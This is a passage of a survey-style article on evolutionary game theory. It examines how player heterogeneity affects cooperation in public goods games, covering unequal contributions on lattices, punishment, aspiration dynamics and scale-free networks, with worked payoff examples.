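# Population heterogeneity and the evolution of cooperation: unequal contributions, punishment and aspirations

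## The symmetric public goods game and its main conclusions

The public goods game is a standard model of cooperation in groups. Each member decides whether to contribute to a common pool, the pool grows by some factor, and everyone takes an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Flores, Vainstein and colleagues, 2023) gives education, health care and environmental protection as real cases with this structure. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each member does best by contributing nothing while the others contribute.

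Economists run the game with volunteers and real money, while evolutionary game theorists analyse it mathematically or simulate it on a computer. The theorists start with a population of simple players, some who contribute (cooperators) and some who don't (defectors), let the players revise their behaviour based on their earnings, and work out which behaviour survives.

Most of this work assumes that the players are all alike. In a symmetric game, group members get the same endowment (the income a player receives each round and may give or keep), their contributions are equally productive, and they draw equal rewards from the pool (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026, *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*). This assumption is unrealistic, but it makes the game easy to solve. The solution is worth following closely because a difference between players might change the answer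 wherever the algebra relies on their being the same.

### One round and the payoff gap

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) uses a group of five (G = 5), a contribution of 1 (c = 1) and a multiplication factor of 3 (r = 3) in its figures. With these values, if only one player contributes, the pool grows from 1 to 3 and each player receives 0.6. The contributor has a net loss of 0.4, while the group as a whole has a net gain of 2. If all five contribute, each gives 1 and receives 3.

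| Other players who contribute | Net payoff from contributing | Net payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

In every row, a player earns exactly 0.4 more by keeping the money than by giving it. But five players earn 2 each if they all give and nothing if they all keep.

The general formula takes two lines. Suppose k of the other G − 1 players contribute c each. A cooperator earns rc(k + 1)/G − c and a defector earns rck/G. Subtract the second from the first:

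payoff gap = c(r/G − 1)

The gap does not depend on k, the number of others who contribute. It is negative whenever r is below G, so free riding gives a player a higher payoff than contributing in a single round.

In a well-mixed population, where groups form at random, cooperators and defectors meet the same number of cooperating partners on average. (In a finite population a cooperator meets very slightly fewer, since it can't be its own partner. With 100 players this widens the gap in the example from 0.4 to about 0.42, and the correction is itself proportional to c.) So the gap inside a group is also the gap between the two strategies across the population. The replicator equation, the usual description of how strategies spread in a very large population, then gives the share x of cooperators a rate of change of

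dx/dt = x(1 − x) · c(r/G − 1)

The sign of r/G − 1 determines whether x rises or falls, regardless of c. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, state the result as a threshold at r = G, below which everybody ends up defecting and above which everybody ends up cooperating. Doubling everyone's contribution c doubles the speed of the change. In the example, where cooperation dies out, the ratio of cooperators to defectors halves every 1.7 units of time when c = 1 and every 0.87 units when c = 2.

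The random mixing matters a great deal. Perc and colleagues also describe the game on a square lattice, a grid on which each player has four permanent neighbours and belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Cooperators there can form clusters and share their gains mostly with one another. They survive once r exceeds 3.74, well below the group size of 5, but don't eliminate defectors until r passes 5.49. Both figures hold for one intermediate level of noise in how players choose.

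### Imitation, self-evaluation and noise

The replicator equation does not describe how individuals make decisions. Modellers who want to include this mostly use one of two families of rules. Players either compare themselves with others or compare their earnings with what they had hoped for.

Under an imitation rule a player looks at one other player and may copy that player's strategy. The probability usually comes from the Fermi function, which modellers borrowed from statistical physics:

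probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − other's payoff)/K])

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, explain the role of the noise K. As K approaches zero, players always copy someone who earns more and never someone who earns less. With a larger K, they sometimes adopt the worse strategy because payoffs fluctuate or players make mistakes. For the payoff gap of 0.4, the formula gives a probability of 0.98 at K = 0.1 that a cooperator who looks at a defector switches, and 0.02 that a defector who looks at a cooperator does. At K = 10 the two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, so payoffs have almost no influence on what players do.

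Many authors write β for 1/K and call it the selection intensity. Under weak selection, β is close to zero and the decision to imitate is nearly a coin flip. The Fermi function is then approximately one half plus a small term proportional to the payoff difference, and theorists like weak selection mainly because this makes the mathematics tractable. There is also a psychological argument for it, since any one game is only a small part of what makes people change their behaviour.

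Payoffs scale with c, so the Fermi function depends on c and K only through their ratio. Flores and colleagues express this as an effective noise of K/c, so raising everyone's contribution has the same effect as making everyone judge payoffs more accurately. In a well-mixed population this does not change the outcome, because more accurate judgement of a negative payoff gap still leads to defection. On a lattice it may change the outcome, because noise affects whether a cluster of cooperators holds together.

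Self-evaluation rules need less information. A player has an aspiration level, α, and tends to switch strategy after earning less than that. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, analysed the simplest version, a finite well-mixed population in which everyone has the same α. The switching probability is the Fermi function again, with the aspiration level in place of the other player's payoff:

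probability of switching = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(α − own payoff)])

A player who earns exactly α flips a coin. A disappointed player switches more often than not, and a satisfied one usually stays put.

Du and colleagues proved that under weak selection the aspiration level α has no effect on which strategy is more frequent. When β is close to zero, the probability of switching strategy is roughly 1/2 + β(α − own payoff)/4. Raising α therefore makes cooperators and defectors more likely to switch by the same amount. The extra switches in the two directions cancel, leaving only the effect of the difference between the two payoffs. In the worked example, at β = 0.1, cooperators settle at about 49.5 per cent of the population whatever α is.

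That figure also shows that both strategies persist, because self-evaluating players try the other strategy whenever they are dissatisfied. If players could only imitate, a strategy that died out would return only if someone tried it at random. Here, "defection wins" means only that defectors make up more than half of the population on average.

The result depends on weak selection, because α matters when β is large. A very high aspiration level leaves everyone permanently dissatisfied and pushes the share of cooperators towards one half. Defectors dominate when a very low aspiration level is combined with strong selection. Cooperators do not become the majority in either case while r is below G.

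Imitation and self-evaluation favour the same strategy in the linear game because its payoff gap is constant. Du and colleagues show that they can favour different strategies when the gap varies. Under weak selection, imitation favours cooperation if the payoff gaps for k = 0, 1, …, G − 1 add up to a positive number. Self-evaluation uses a weighted sum in which evenly mixed groups count for more, because players who keep switching strategies form such groups most often. For example, if everyone in a group of ten loses everything unless at least seven contribute, imitation favours cooperation only if r exceeds 3, while self-evaluation favours it for any r above 1. A claim about which strategy selection favours must therefore specify how players learn, which matters whenever two models of unequal players seem to disagree.

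### Punishment and second-order free riding

When r is below G, a well-mixed population of either kind of learner ends up with mostly or entirely defectors. The best-known remedy is peer punishment, which adds a third strategy, the punisher. A punisher contributes like a cooperator and then pays a punishment cost to inflict a loss on each defector in the group. This loss is called the severity of the punishment, or the fine.

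Sasaki and Uchida work through a case with a cost of 0.03 and a fine of 0.5 for each act of punishment, keeping G = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. A lone punisher among defectors loses 0.4 on its contribution and another 0.12 on punishing four people, while the defectors' payoffs hardly change. In a population of only punishers and defectors, the payoffs imply that punishers earn more than defectors only when they make up at least about a quarter of the population, and that a fine below 0.1 would not be enough however many punishers there were.

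Suppose punishers have got past that point and defection has disappeared. Punishers can still lose ground to second-order free riders, the ordinary cooperators who contribute but leave the punishing to others. While any defectors remain, these cooperators earn more than punishers by exactly the amount that punishers spend on punishment. Once no defectors remain, the two types earn the same and selection does not act between them. But error or immigration occasionally introduces a defector, and each time the punishers spend some of their payoff on punishing it, so their share falls slightly relative to the cooperators. In the example, once punishers fall below a fifth of the population, the expected fine no longer outweighs the 0.4 that a defector saves, and defectors spread again. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) describes the problem as a second public goods dilemma on top of the first.

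Perc and colleagues divide both the fine and the cost by G − 1 in the same model, so their fine is the most a defector can lose when every other group member punishes. Comparing severities between papers therefore requires checking which convention each uses.

Punishers certainly decline in well-mixed populations where nobody can opt out, but they may not in other settings. According to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025), the option of abstaining from the game gives punishment one way to emerge. In the simulations in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (2010), giving players fixed neighbours is enough to remove the second-order problem.

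Wu, García and colleagues (2013) point out in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that the selection intensity β changes only the speed of evolution in an infinitely large population, much as c does, but in a finite population it can also change how the strategies rank by abundance. In their opening example, a compulsory public goods game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors overtake them at moderate intensities. When Wu and colleagues drew three-strategy games at random, the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of them. Results that hold under weak selection may therefore not hold under stronger selection.

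### Repetition and equal endowments

Repeated play can sustain cooperation without any fines. Let there be another round with probability δ, the continuation probability, and let players stop contributing for good once anyone has held back. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, prove that full cooperation is possible in equilibrium exactly when this threat deters every single player. If all contributions have the same multiplication factor, and a player holds a share s of the group's total endowment, the condition for that player is

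δ · (r/G) · (1 − s) ≥ (1 − r/G) · s

The left side reflects what the player stands to lose, which is a share of everyone else's future contributions. The right side is what the player gains by holding back now. A rich player has more to gain and less to lose, so the richest member of the group is always the hardest to keep contributing.

With G = 5 and r = 3, full cooperation requires a continuation probability δ of at least 1/6 if endowments are equal. If one player holds half of the wealth, δ must be at least 2/3. At 60 per cent, δ would have to equal 1, so full cooperation is impossible in any game that might end. Equality helps only because it makes the largest share as small as possible. Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated players who revise their strategies over time. As Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) state in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation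 in asymmetric social dilemmas*, endowment inequality should be as small as possible if the players are otherwise symmetric.

### The conclusions

Four results of the symmetric models have since met cases in which players differ:

1. The size of a contribution does not affect which strategy wins. In a well-mixed population it multiplies the payoff gap, which changes the speed of selection and leaves its direction alone.
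2. Equal endowments suit cooperation best. This is a result about repeated games with proportional returns. In a single round nobody has a reason to contribute, however the money is distributed.
3. One cost and one fine are enough to describe punishment, and punishers lose to contributors who do not punish as long as defectors remain.
4. Under weak selection, a common aspiration level does not affect which strategy is more frequent. Giving each player a personal level is an obvious next step, and the cancellation described above does not automatically survive it.

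Researchers who began to relax the symmetry assumption soon claimed more broadly that diversity among players helps cooperation. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) cites work in which socially diverse populations outperform uniform ones over a wide range of parameters, but adds that heterogeneity does not always favour cooperation. This caveat deserves more weight than it usually gets, because "diversity" covers differences in wealth, skill, number of contacts, strictness and ambition, and there is no obvious reason why these should all affect cooperation in the same way.

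### Copied traits and fixed traits

It also matters whether a difference between players is copied along with strategy or stays fixed. In the lattice model of Flores and colleagues, cooperators start with contributions of various sizes, and contribution size is a copied trait because a player who copies a neighbour's strategy also copies the size of the neighbour's contribution. Endowment is a fixed trait in the model of Hauser and colleagues, where each player receives the same endowment every round even after changing strategy.

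Selection can act on a trait that players copy. "Contribute 0.5" and "contribute 2" are then competing strategies, and a population that starts out diverse may become uniform. If a trait is fixed, the mix of rich and poor or strong and weak players stays the same, and only behaviour changes. Imitation is then also less reliable, since a player may copy someone whose strategy succeeded only because of circumstances the copier doesn't share.

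McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric evolutionary games*, gave the distinction its theoretical footing. In their scheme reproduction passes on both strategy and underlying type, while imitation passes on the strategy alone. In a symmetric game nobody could tell these two processes apart, because there is no type to pass on, and the mathematics is identical. Once players differ, the processes come apart. (Flores and colleagues let imitators pick up the amount along with the act, so the word "imitation" in a paper doesn't settle which kind of trait it is about. That choice is sensible enough for something as visible as the size of a gift. Nobody can acquire a neighbour's salary by watching.)

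McAvoy and Hauert illustrate the difference with the donation game, in which a cooperator incurs a cost to give a partner a benefit. When costs and benefits vary from person to person but are fixed traits, a population under weak selection, on a large network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, behaves like a uniform one with the average cost and benefit. The result can differ when offspring inherit these traits. Under one of the reproduction rules they study, cooperation can never increase in a uniform population, but with inherited variation, cooperators whose costs are below the population average increase for a while before defectors displace them.

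The averaging result has limits. McAvoy and Hauert tested it in the snowdrift game, a related game in which two players can share the work of a job that benefits both. Their simulations deviated from the averaged prediction at β = 0.1, and the prediction failed completely at β = 0.5.

*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) considers a one-shot public goods game in which each player i has a fixed contribution cᵢ and a fixed multiplication factor rᵢ, often called productivity. Player i's incentive to defect is cᵢ(1 − rᵢ/G), which is the symmetric payoff gap with the sign reversed and player i's own values inserted. It doesn't depend on the other players' contributions or productivities. In a group of five where everyone has a factor of 3, a player who contributes 0.5 would gain 0.2 by defecting, and a player who contributes 2 would gain 0.8. Fixed differences can therefore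 support cooperation only through something that a single well-mixed round leaves out, such as repetition, neighbours or punishment.

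## Cooperators who contribute different amounts on a lattice

If players copy both the decision to contribute and the amount, differences in contribution size harm cooperation in a well-mixed population whenever r is below G. The effect on a lattice is less clear, and researchers who simulated almost the same game have reached opposite conclusions.

### Copied amounts in a well-mixed population

Let c be a player's contribution, with defectors counted as c = 0, and let c̄ be the population average. In a group that forms at random, the other G − 1 members put in (G − 1)c̄ on average, whoever the player is. The player's expected payoff is therefore

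(r/G)[c + (G − 1)c̄] − c

Each extra unit contributed costs the player 1 − r/G, so a player who gives c earns (1 − r/G)(c − c̄) less than the population average. Under the replicator equation, the share xᵢ of players who give cᵢ shrinks or grows in proportion to this difference. Multiplying each share's rate of change by cᵢ and adding up gives the rate of change of the average:

dc̄/dt = −(1 − r/G) · Σ xᵢcᵢ(cᵢ − c̄) = −(1 − r/G) · Var(c)

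The mean contribution falls at a rate of (1 − r/G) times the variance of contributions. This is a special case of the Price equation, a general identity about selection. According to *The Price equation program* (2018), if a trait passes on unchanged, its average changes by the covariance between the trait and fitness. Payoff here is linear in c with slope −(1 − r/G), so the covariance equals this slope times the variance.

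With G = 5 and r = 3, the average contribution falls at 0.4 times the variance. If everyone gives 1, the variance is zero and the average does not change. If half the players give 0.5 and half give 1.5, the average is still 1 but starts to fall at 0.1 per unit of time. If half give nothing and half give 2, it starts to fall at 0.4. The ratio of players who give 2 to players who give 0.5 halves about every 1.2 units of time, and eventually only the smallest amount present at the start is left. When r is greater than G, the average rises instead, and a larger variance makes it rise faster.

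None of this applies when contributions are fixed, because selection cannot remove the large ones. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, a player whose own multiplication factor is below the group size, whether its contribution is large or small, cooperates less than half the time in the long run unless random changes of strategy favour cooperation.

### Contribution size as noise

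In 2023, Flores and colleagues simulated copied contributions on lattices. They placed 10,000 players on a square lattice and ran separate simulations on a triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours and G = 7. Half the players started as cooperators, in random positions, and players imitated their neighbours by the Fermi rule with K = 0.1.

They used the focal version of the game, in which a player's payoff comes only from the group made up of that player and its neighbours. In the classic version, a player adds up its payoffs from all the groups it belongs to. The threshold of 3.74 given earlier is for the classic game, so it cannot be compared with the focal thresholds below.

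Take first a population in which every cooperator gives the same amount c. When a cooperator and a neighbouring defector compare earnings, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is

c(r · ΔN/G − 1)

where ΔN is the number of cooperators in the cooperator's group minus the number in the defector's group. The Fermi rule divides this difference by K, so here too c and K matter only through the effective noise K/c. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, had already noted that the usual choice of c = 1 is really a choice of how much noise to have.

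On the square lattice, the 2023 simulations give these critical values of r:

| Contribution of every cooperator | Effective noise K/c | Critical r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | about 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 4.58 |
| 2 | 0.05 | about 4.8 |

Cooperators survive at the lowest multiplication factor r when they contribute about 0.4, and smaller or larger contributions require a higher r. This optimum depends on K. It corresponds to an effective noise of 0.25 at K = 0.1, and at K = 1 the best contribution would be about 4. On the triangular lattice there is no best contribution, because the critical r keeps falling as the contribution grows.

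The difference between the lattices arises at the edges of clusters. With almost no noise, a cooperator beats a neighbouring defector exactly when r is greater than G/ΔN. When a straight edge separates cooperators from defectors on the square lattice, a cooperator on the edge has three cooperating neighbours, which makes four cooperators in its group. The defector opposite has one cooperator in its group, so ΔN is 3 and the cooperator can convert the defector once r exceeds 5/3.

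But the convert is then vulnerable, with one cooperator behind it and defectors on its other three sides. Each defector beside it touches two cooperators, the convert and a member of the old edge, so the convert's group and the defector's group contain equal numbers of cooperators and the defector earns more at any r. Against the defector in front, ΔN is only 1 and the convert earns more only if r exceeds 5. Flores and colleagues found in 2022 that, with little noise, such losses outnumber the gains on the square lattice and cooperators die out whenever r is below G.

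On the triangular lattice, a defector that has switched to cooperation has two cooperators behind it. ΔN is 2 against the defectors in front of it, so an r of 3.5 is enough for clusters of cooperators to grow, even while lines of defectors cut into them. The two strategies coexist for r between G/2 and G.

This explains why noise helps cooperators on the square lattice but not on the triangular one. On the square lattice, cooperators with r below G are certain to die out without noise, so mistakes can only help them, presumably by letting an exposed new cooperator last until others join it. Too much noise makes payoffs irrelevant. For games played in pairs, which behave like the focal game, Szolnoki and colleagues found that the threshold on the square lattice goes to r = G when noise is either very low or very high, so the lowest threshold must lie at some intermediate level of noise. On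 the triangular lattice, the threshold is already lowest without noise, and any noise raises it.

### Why a small contributor acts as a defector

Now let contributions differ, and leave defectors out for the moment. Suppose some players give a large amount and the rest a small amount, and call the difference Δc. If a group contains N large contributors, its pool is

G · (small amount) + N · Δc

The first term is the same in every group. After multiplication and sharing, it gives each player r times the small amount, and each player also pays at least the small amount. Everyone therefore receives the same bonus of (r − 1) times the small amount, which cancels when two players compare payoffs. What remains is the ordinary public goods game, in which the large contributors give Δc and the small contributors give nothing. The difference in payoff between a large and a small contributor is

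Δc(r · ΔN/G − 1)

with ΔN now counting large contributors. This is the earlier formula for cooperators and defectors with Δc in place of c. Flores and colleagues obtain it by subtracting one payoff from the other, and conclude that the smaller contributor behaves as a defector and the larger as a cooperator who gives the difference.

The simulations, which started with contributions of 0.5, 1 and 2 and no defectors, agree with the algebra. Where players giving 1 live among players giving 0.5, the share of larger contributors follows the same curve as the share of cooperators in a population of defectors and cooperators who give 0.5. Where players giving 2 live among players giving 0.5, it follows the curve for cooperators who give 1.5 among defectors.

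At r = 3.7, the players giving 0.5 take over the whole lattice, just as defectors would. At r = 4.78, the players giving 2 survive in clusters surrounded by players giving 0.5, and at r = 5.1 the players giving 2 are taking over. Surprisingly, the players giving 1 die out at r = 4.78 when all three amounts are present, although they can coexist for a while with either of the other groups alone.

The formula also implies that variety matters little once the remaining amounts are nearly equal. When two amounts are close, Δc is very small and the effective noise K/Δc is very large, so selection hardly distinguishes between them and either may persist by chance.

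### Large contributors that survive only beside small ones

When defectors are added back, which cooperators survive depends on r. Flores and colleagues gave the initial cooperators on the square lattice contributions of 0.5, 1 or 2 in equal proportions. Just above r = 4.3, only those giving 0.5 survive alongside the defectors. As r approaches 4.58, players giving 1 also survive, although they would die out at these values if the only other players were defectors. Above 4.58, they could survive against defectors without the players giving 0.5. The two groups still coexist at first, but as r rises further, the players giving 1 displace those giving 0.5.

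The same happens with players who give 2. Slightly below their threshold of r = 4.8, they persist only near smaller contributors. In one run at r = 4.77, Flores and colleagues placed one cluster of players giving 2 next to players giving 0.5 and another alone among defectors. Only the cluster next to the players giving 0.5 survived. At r = 4.81, both clusters survived. At still higher values of r, the players giving 2 are the only cooperators left.

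Flores and colleagues call this parasitism. The large contributors reduce the number of small contributors, and the total number of cooperators falls as well.

The formula for Δc suggests why a large contributor needs a lower r among small contributors than among defectors. Among defectors, a player giving 1 has an effective noise of 0.1 and needs r to exceed 4.58. Among players giving 0.5, only the difference of 0.5 counts, so the effective noise is 0.2 and an r of roughly 4.3 is enough. Similarly, a player giving 2 needs an r of about 4.58 among players giving 1, compared with 4.8 among defectors. These figures are exact only when no defectors are present, but the direction of the effect is right. A large contributor gives more than the best amount, and a neighbour's contribution brings the difference between the two closer to that amount.

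### Choosing a uniform population for comparison

In these simulations, the effect of varied contributions on cooperation depends on the uniform population used for comparison. For r below 5, the mixture of 0.5, 1 and 2 sustains more cooperators than a population in which every cooperator gives 2, but fewer than one in which every cooperator gives 0.5.

Flores and colleagues compared mixed populations with the best uniform population, in which every cooperator contributed an amount c near 0.4. When they drew initial contributions at random between 0.4 and 5, the share of cooperators matched that of the uniform population near r = 4.3, because the larger contributors died out early. For r between about 4.4 and 5, the share was lower and varied a good deal from run to run. Only one contribution amount survived in each run when r was below 4.7, but two could coexist when r was between 4.7 and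 4.8, and up to three between 4.8 and 4.9. When initial contributions ranged only up to the best amount, the mixture did exactly as well as the uniform population, and no mixture did better.

The standard for cooperation here is how many players cooperate, regardless of how much each contributes. One player who gives 2 adds as much to the pool as five players who give 0.4, so a population with fewer cooperators may still produce more of the public good. In the simulations with contributions between 0.4 and 5, the average surviving contribution rises with r over the range where cooperators are scarcer than in the uniform population. The phrase "jeopardize cooperation" in the paper's title refers only to how many people contribute.

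Huang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Heterogeneous Investments on the Evolution of Cooperation*, had reached the opposite conclusion using nearly the same model. They also simulated the focal game on a square lattice with K = 0.1, and drew each cooperator's contribution at random from a range centred on 1. A wider range lowered both the r at which cooperators first survive and the r at which they take over, and the widest range, from 0 to 2, helped cooperators most.

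Their standard was a uniform population with c = 1, which has a critical r of about 4.58 in the simulations of Flores and colleagues. A contribution of 0.4 brings the critical r down to about 4.3. Once the range is wide enough to include 0.4, players who copy amounts can find the better value, and the threshold drops by up to 0.28. Widening the range further should achieve nothing more, and Flores and colleagues point out that the threshold in the earlier study does level off. Measured against c = 1, the mixture looks beneficial, but a uniform population giving 0.4 would have done just as well. (The two sets of thresholds need not agree exactly, since Huang and colleagues also charged players a small cost for changing strategy.)

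Besides the choice of standard, the outcome depends on what imitators copy. Huang and colleagues ran one version in which imitators copied the contribution along with the strategy, as in the later model, and another in which they copied only the strategy and each player kept its own contribution. Cooperation did better when contributions stayed fixed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the variety in contributions, which copying destroys. With an initial range of 0.2 to 1.8 and r = 5.2, the fixed contributions remained spread over the whole range, while the copied ones ended up at eight values between 1.786 and 1.799.

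With copying, the surviving amounts are all about 1.8 and differ by at most 0.013, so the population is practically uniform. That difference corresponds to an effective noise of nearly 8, which probably explains why eight values remained instead of one. The version with copying therefore provides little evidence about the effect of lasting variety. The version with fixed amounts does preserve variety, and its advantage over copying is the best evidence in these simulations that differences between players can help. The evidence is incomplete because neither study compared fixed, varied contributions with a uniform population at the best amount. Huang and colleagues suggest that varied contributions create a wider spread of payoff differences, which makes defectors more likely to imitate cooperators, but they did not test this separately.

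### Contributions that follow the number of cooperators nearby

Benefits were much larger in other simulations, for a different reason. In *Role of Investment Heterogeneity in the Cooperation on Spatial Public Goods Game* (Yuan and Xia, 2014), a cooperator's contribution to each group is the fraction of cooperators in that group, raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 0, every cooperator gives 1, as in the usual game. With an exponent of 1, a lone cooperator in a group of five gives 0.2, and each member of a fully cooperative group gives 1.

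In their simulations of the classic game, raising the exponent lowered both thresholds. At an exponent of 2 they nearly coincided, so a small increase in r took the population from all defectors to all cooperators. At r = 3, cooperators died out under the usual rule but recovered and spread under the new one.

The rule changes the incentives within a single group, which is easy to check from the formula. With G = 5 and r = 3, the gain from cooperating instead of defecting is:

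| Other cooperators in the group | Exponent 0 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.08 | −0.016 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.04 | 0.008 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.04 | 0.248 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.08 | 0.464 |

With an exponent of 1, a player earns more by cooperating than by free riding when three or four others cooperate. A member who defects from a fully cooperative group saves a contribution of 1, but also causes each of the other four to give 0.8 instead of 1. The defector's share of the pool drops from 3 to 1.92, a loss of 1.08. When a group has few cooperators, each of them risks very little. These payoffs imply that even without a lattice, in a large well-mixed population, cooperation spreads once more than half the players cooperate.

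That makes it a coordination game, in which the best choice is to do what most others do. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Investment preference promotes cooperation in spatial public goods game*, found that a similar rule leads to coordination when cooperators invest according to the share of cooperators they remember in each group. The study covered both well-mixed and structured populations.

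Every cooperator in Yuan and Xia's model follows the same rule. They contribute different amounts only because their surroundings differ, so two cooperators who swapped places would also swap contributions. The benefit comes from conditional giving, and the model provides no evidence that a population of different people cooperates better than one of similar people.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous investments promote cooperation in evolutionary public goods games*, also made contributions depend on the fraction of cooperators in a group. They concluded from the payoffs at the edges of clusters that this rule makes clusters more robust against invading defectors. This fits the table above, since contributions are largest inside a cluster and defectors at its edge collect less. The study does not separate the effect of unequal contributions from the effect of the rule that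 sets them. A proper control would give cooperators the same spread of contributions but assign them without regard to their neighbours.

*Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (2025) also models players on a square lattice, where cooperators' willingness to invest in a group equals the number of cooperators in it.

### Small changes in contribution, and other ways of counting payoffs

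*Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler answer for contributions that can change gradually. In its model, contributions can take any value from 0 to 1, and offspring inherit their parent's contribution, with occasional small mutations. Each player collects payoffs from all its groups. When a randomly chosen player dies, its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to succeed.

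In the linear game, they derived a threshold of

r = G²/(G + 2)

which is about 3.57 for groups of five. Below it, contributions shrink to nothing, and above it they grow to the maximum. The amount that players currently give does not affect the threshold, so there is no best contribution like the 0.4 of the focal game. Simulations on a square lattice of 10,000 players, with mutations of about 0.01, went in the predicted directions.

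Intermediate contributions can last if the returns are not linear. Luo and colleagues found that when each extra unit in the pool adds less than the one before, players may all settle on roughly the same intermediate amount, about 0.53 in one example. When returns rise steeply around a threshold, the result can depend on how much players gave at the start. Their analysis did not predict a lasting split into high and low contributors in any of these cases.

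The contrast with Flores and colleagues partly reflects how payoffs are counted. On a square lattice, a player's payoff in the focal game depends on five players, including itself. In the classic game it depends on thirteen, because the neighbours' own neighbours also count. Flores and colleagues worked out in 2022 that the four nearest players and the four diagonal ones each share two groups with the central player, and another four share one group.

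Szolnoki and colleagues found that these shared groups have much the same effect as adding triangles to the lattice. When players collect payoffs from all their groups, reducing noise always lowers the threshold for cooperators to survive, on both square and triangular lattices. An intermediate noise level is therefore no longer best for cooperation, and an intermediate contribution should no longer be best either.

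Flores and colleagues expect the classic game on any regular lattice to resemble their triangular case, where large contributors who survive the first steps and form clusters eventually displace the small ones. A mixture then does better than a uniform population of small contributors and no worse than a uniform population of large ones. They did not simulate the classic game with copied contributions, so this remains a prediction. The harm they measured from varied contributions occurred in the focal game on the square lattice, for r between about 4.4 and 5, and they expect the same on other lattices without triangles.

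In all the lattices in these studies, every player also has the same number of neighbours and therefore the same number of groups to contribute to.

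## Contributions that depend on a player's position in a network

In a network where a few people have many contacts and most have few, well-connected people belong to more groups, and a modeller has to decide whether they also contribute more in total. *Social diversity promotes the emergence of cooperation in public goods games* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2008) compares both options. Cooperators survived at a far lower multiplication factor when everyone had the same total budget to divide among their groups than when people in more groups contributed more.

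### One cost per game or one budget for all games

In the model, each player forms a group with its neighbours, so a player with k neighbours takes part in k + 1 games, one centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour. If the contribution per game is fixed, a cooperator contributes c to each game, or c(k + 1) in total. If the total contribution is fixed at c, a cooperator contributes c/(k + 1) to each game.

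Each player's number of neighbours is fixed. A player who copies a cooperator starts to contribute, but the copier's own position determines the amount, unlike in the lattice models, where imitators also copy the amount.

The simulations had 1,000 players with four neighbours on average. On regular networks, every player had exactly four. The other networks were scale-free, which here means that the number of players with k neighbours fell roughly as 1/k³. Most players had two or three neighbours, and a few, the hubs, had very many. Half the players, chosen at random, started as cooperators. Each player added up its payoffs from all its games and compared the total with that of one random neighbour. If the neighbour had earned more, the player copied it with a probability proportional to the difference.

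Marta Santos (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations*, her doctoral thesis, went through the same model in more detail. The two works together give these thresholds, converted here from multiples of the average group size:

| Network and rule | Cooperators survive from r of about | Cooperators are the majority from r of about |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, either rule | 3.5 | 3.5 |
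| Scale-free, fixed cost per game | 2.5 | 3 |
| Scale-free, fixed budget | 1.25 | less than 2 |

On a regular network, the budget rule divides every contribution by five, which doesn't affect the outcome because the copying rule depends only on the relative size of payoff differences. On a scale-free network, the budget rule halves the r that cooperators need to survive. The smallest groups in these networks have three members, so at r = 1.25 each contribution returns less to the contributor than they put in, in every game.

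Players in scale-free networks differ in the size of their groups and in the number of games they play. To separate the two effects, Marta Santos ran simulations in which a player's payoff came only from the game centred on that player. With a fixed cost per game, scale-free networks did no better than regular ones, so differences in group size alone do not help. With a fixed budget, cooperators needed an r of about 2 if only their own games counted, and about 1.5 if only their neighbours' games counted. The advantage of scale-free networks also shrank as the average number of neighbours rose.

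### A hub and its leaves

The smallest network with a hub is a star, in which one player has many neighbours and each of the others, the leaves, is connected only to the hub. In a star with eight leaves, r = 1.5 and a budget of 1 for each cooperator, the smallest groups have two members, so a contribution to any game returns less to the contributor than the amount contributed.

The hub plays nine games and, if it cooperates, pays 1/9 into each. A leaf plays two games, its own and the hub's, and pays 1/2 into each if it cooperates. Suppose the hub and four of the leaves cooperate:

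- The hub's game collects 2.11, and each of the nine players receives 0.35.
- A game centred on a cooperating leaf collects 0.61, and the leaf and the hub receive 0.46 each.
- A game centred on a defecting leaf collects only the hub's 0.11, and both receive 0.08.

The hub collects from all nine games and ends up with 1.52 after contributing its budget. The table compares this with the payoff of a defecting hub in the same position.

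| | Hub cooperates | Hub defects |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's payoff | 1.52 | 1.83 |
| Payoff of a cooperating leaf | −0.19 | −0.29 |
| Payoff of a defecting leaf | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Hub's payoff after all leaves have copied it | 3.35 | 0 |

At first the hub earns 0.31 more by defecting than by cooperating, as it must in a social dilemma. But the leaves end up copying the hub whether it cooperates or defects, because it is the richest player either way and they have nobody else to copy. A cooperating hub's income therefore more than doubles as its leaves start contributing, while a defecting hub is left with nothing once its leaves defect too.

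The ruined hub then needs a cooperator to copy. Marta Santos joined two stars at their hubs and made one hub the only defector. Its leaves copy it sooner than the other hub does, because they earn less and a larger payoff difference makes copying more likely. Once they have all defected, the cooperating hub earns more than the defecting one if

r > 4M/(M² − 4)

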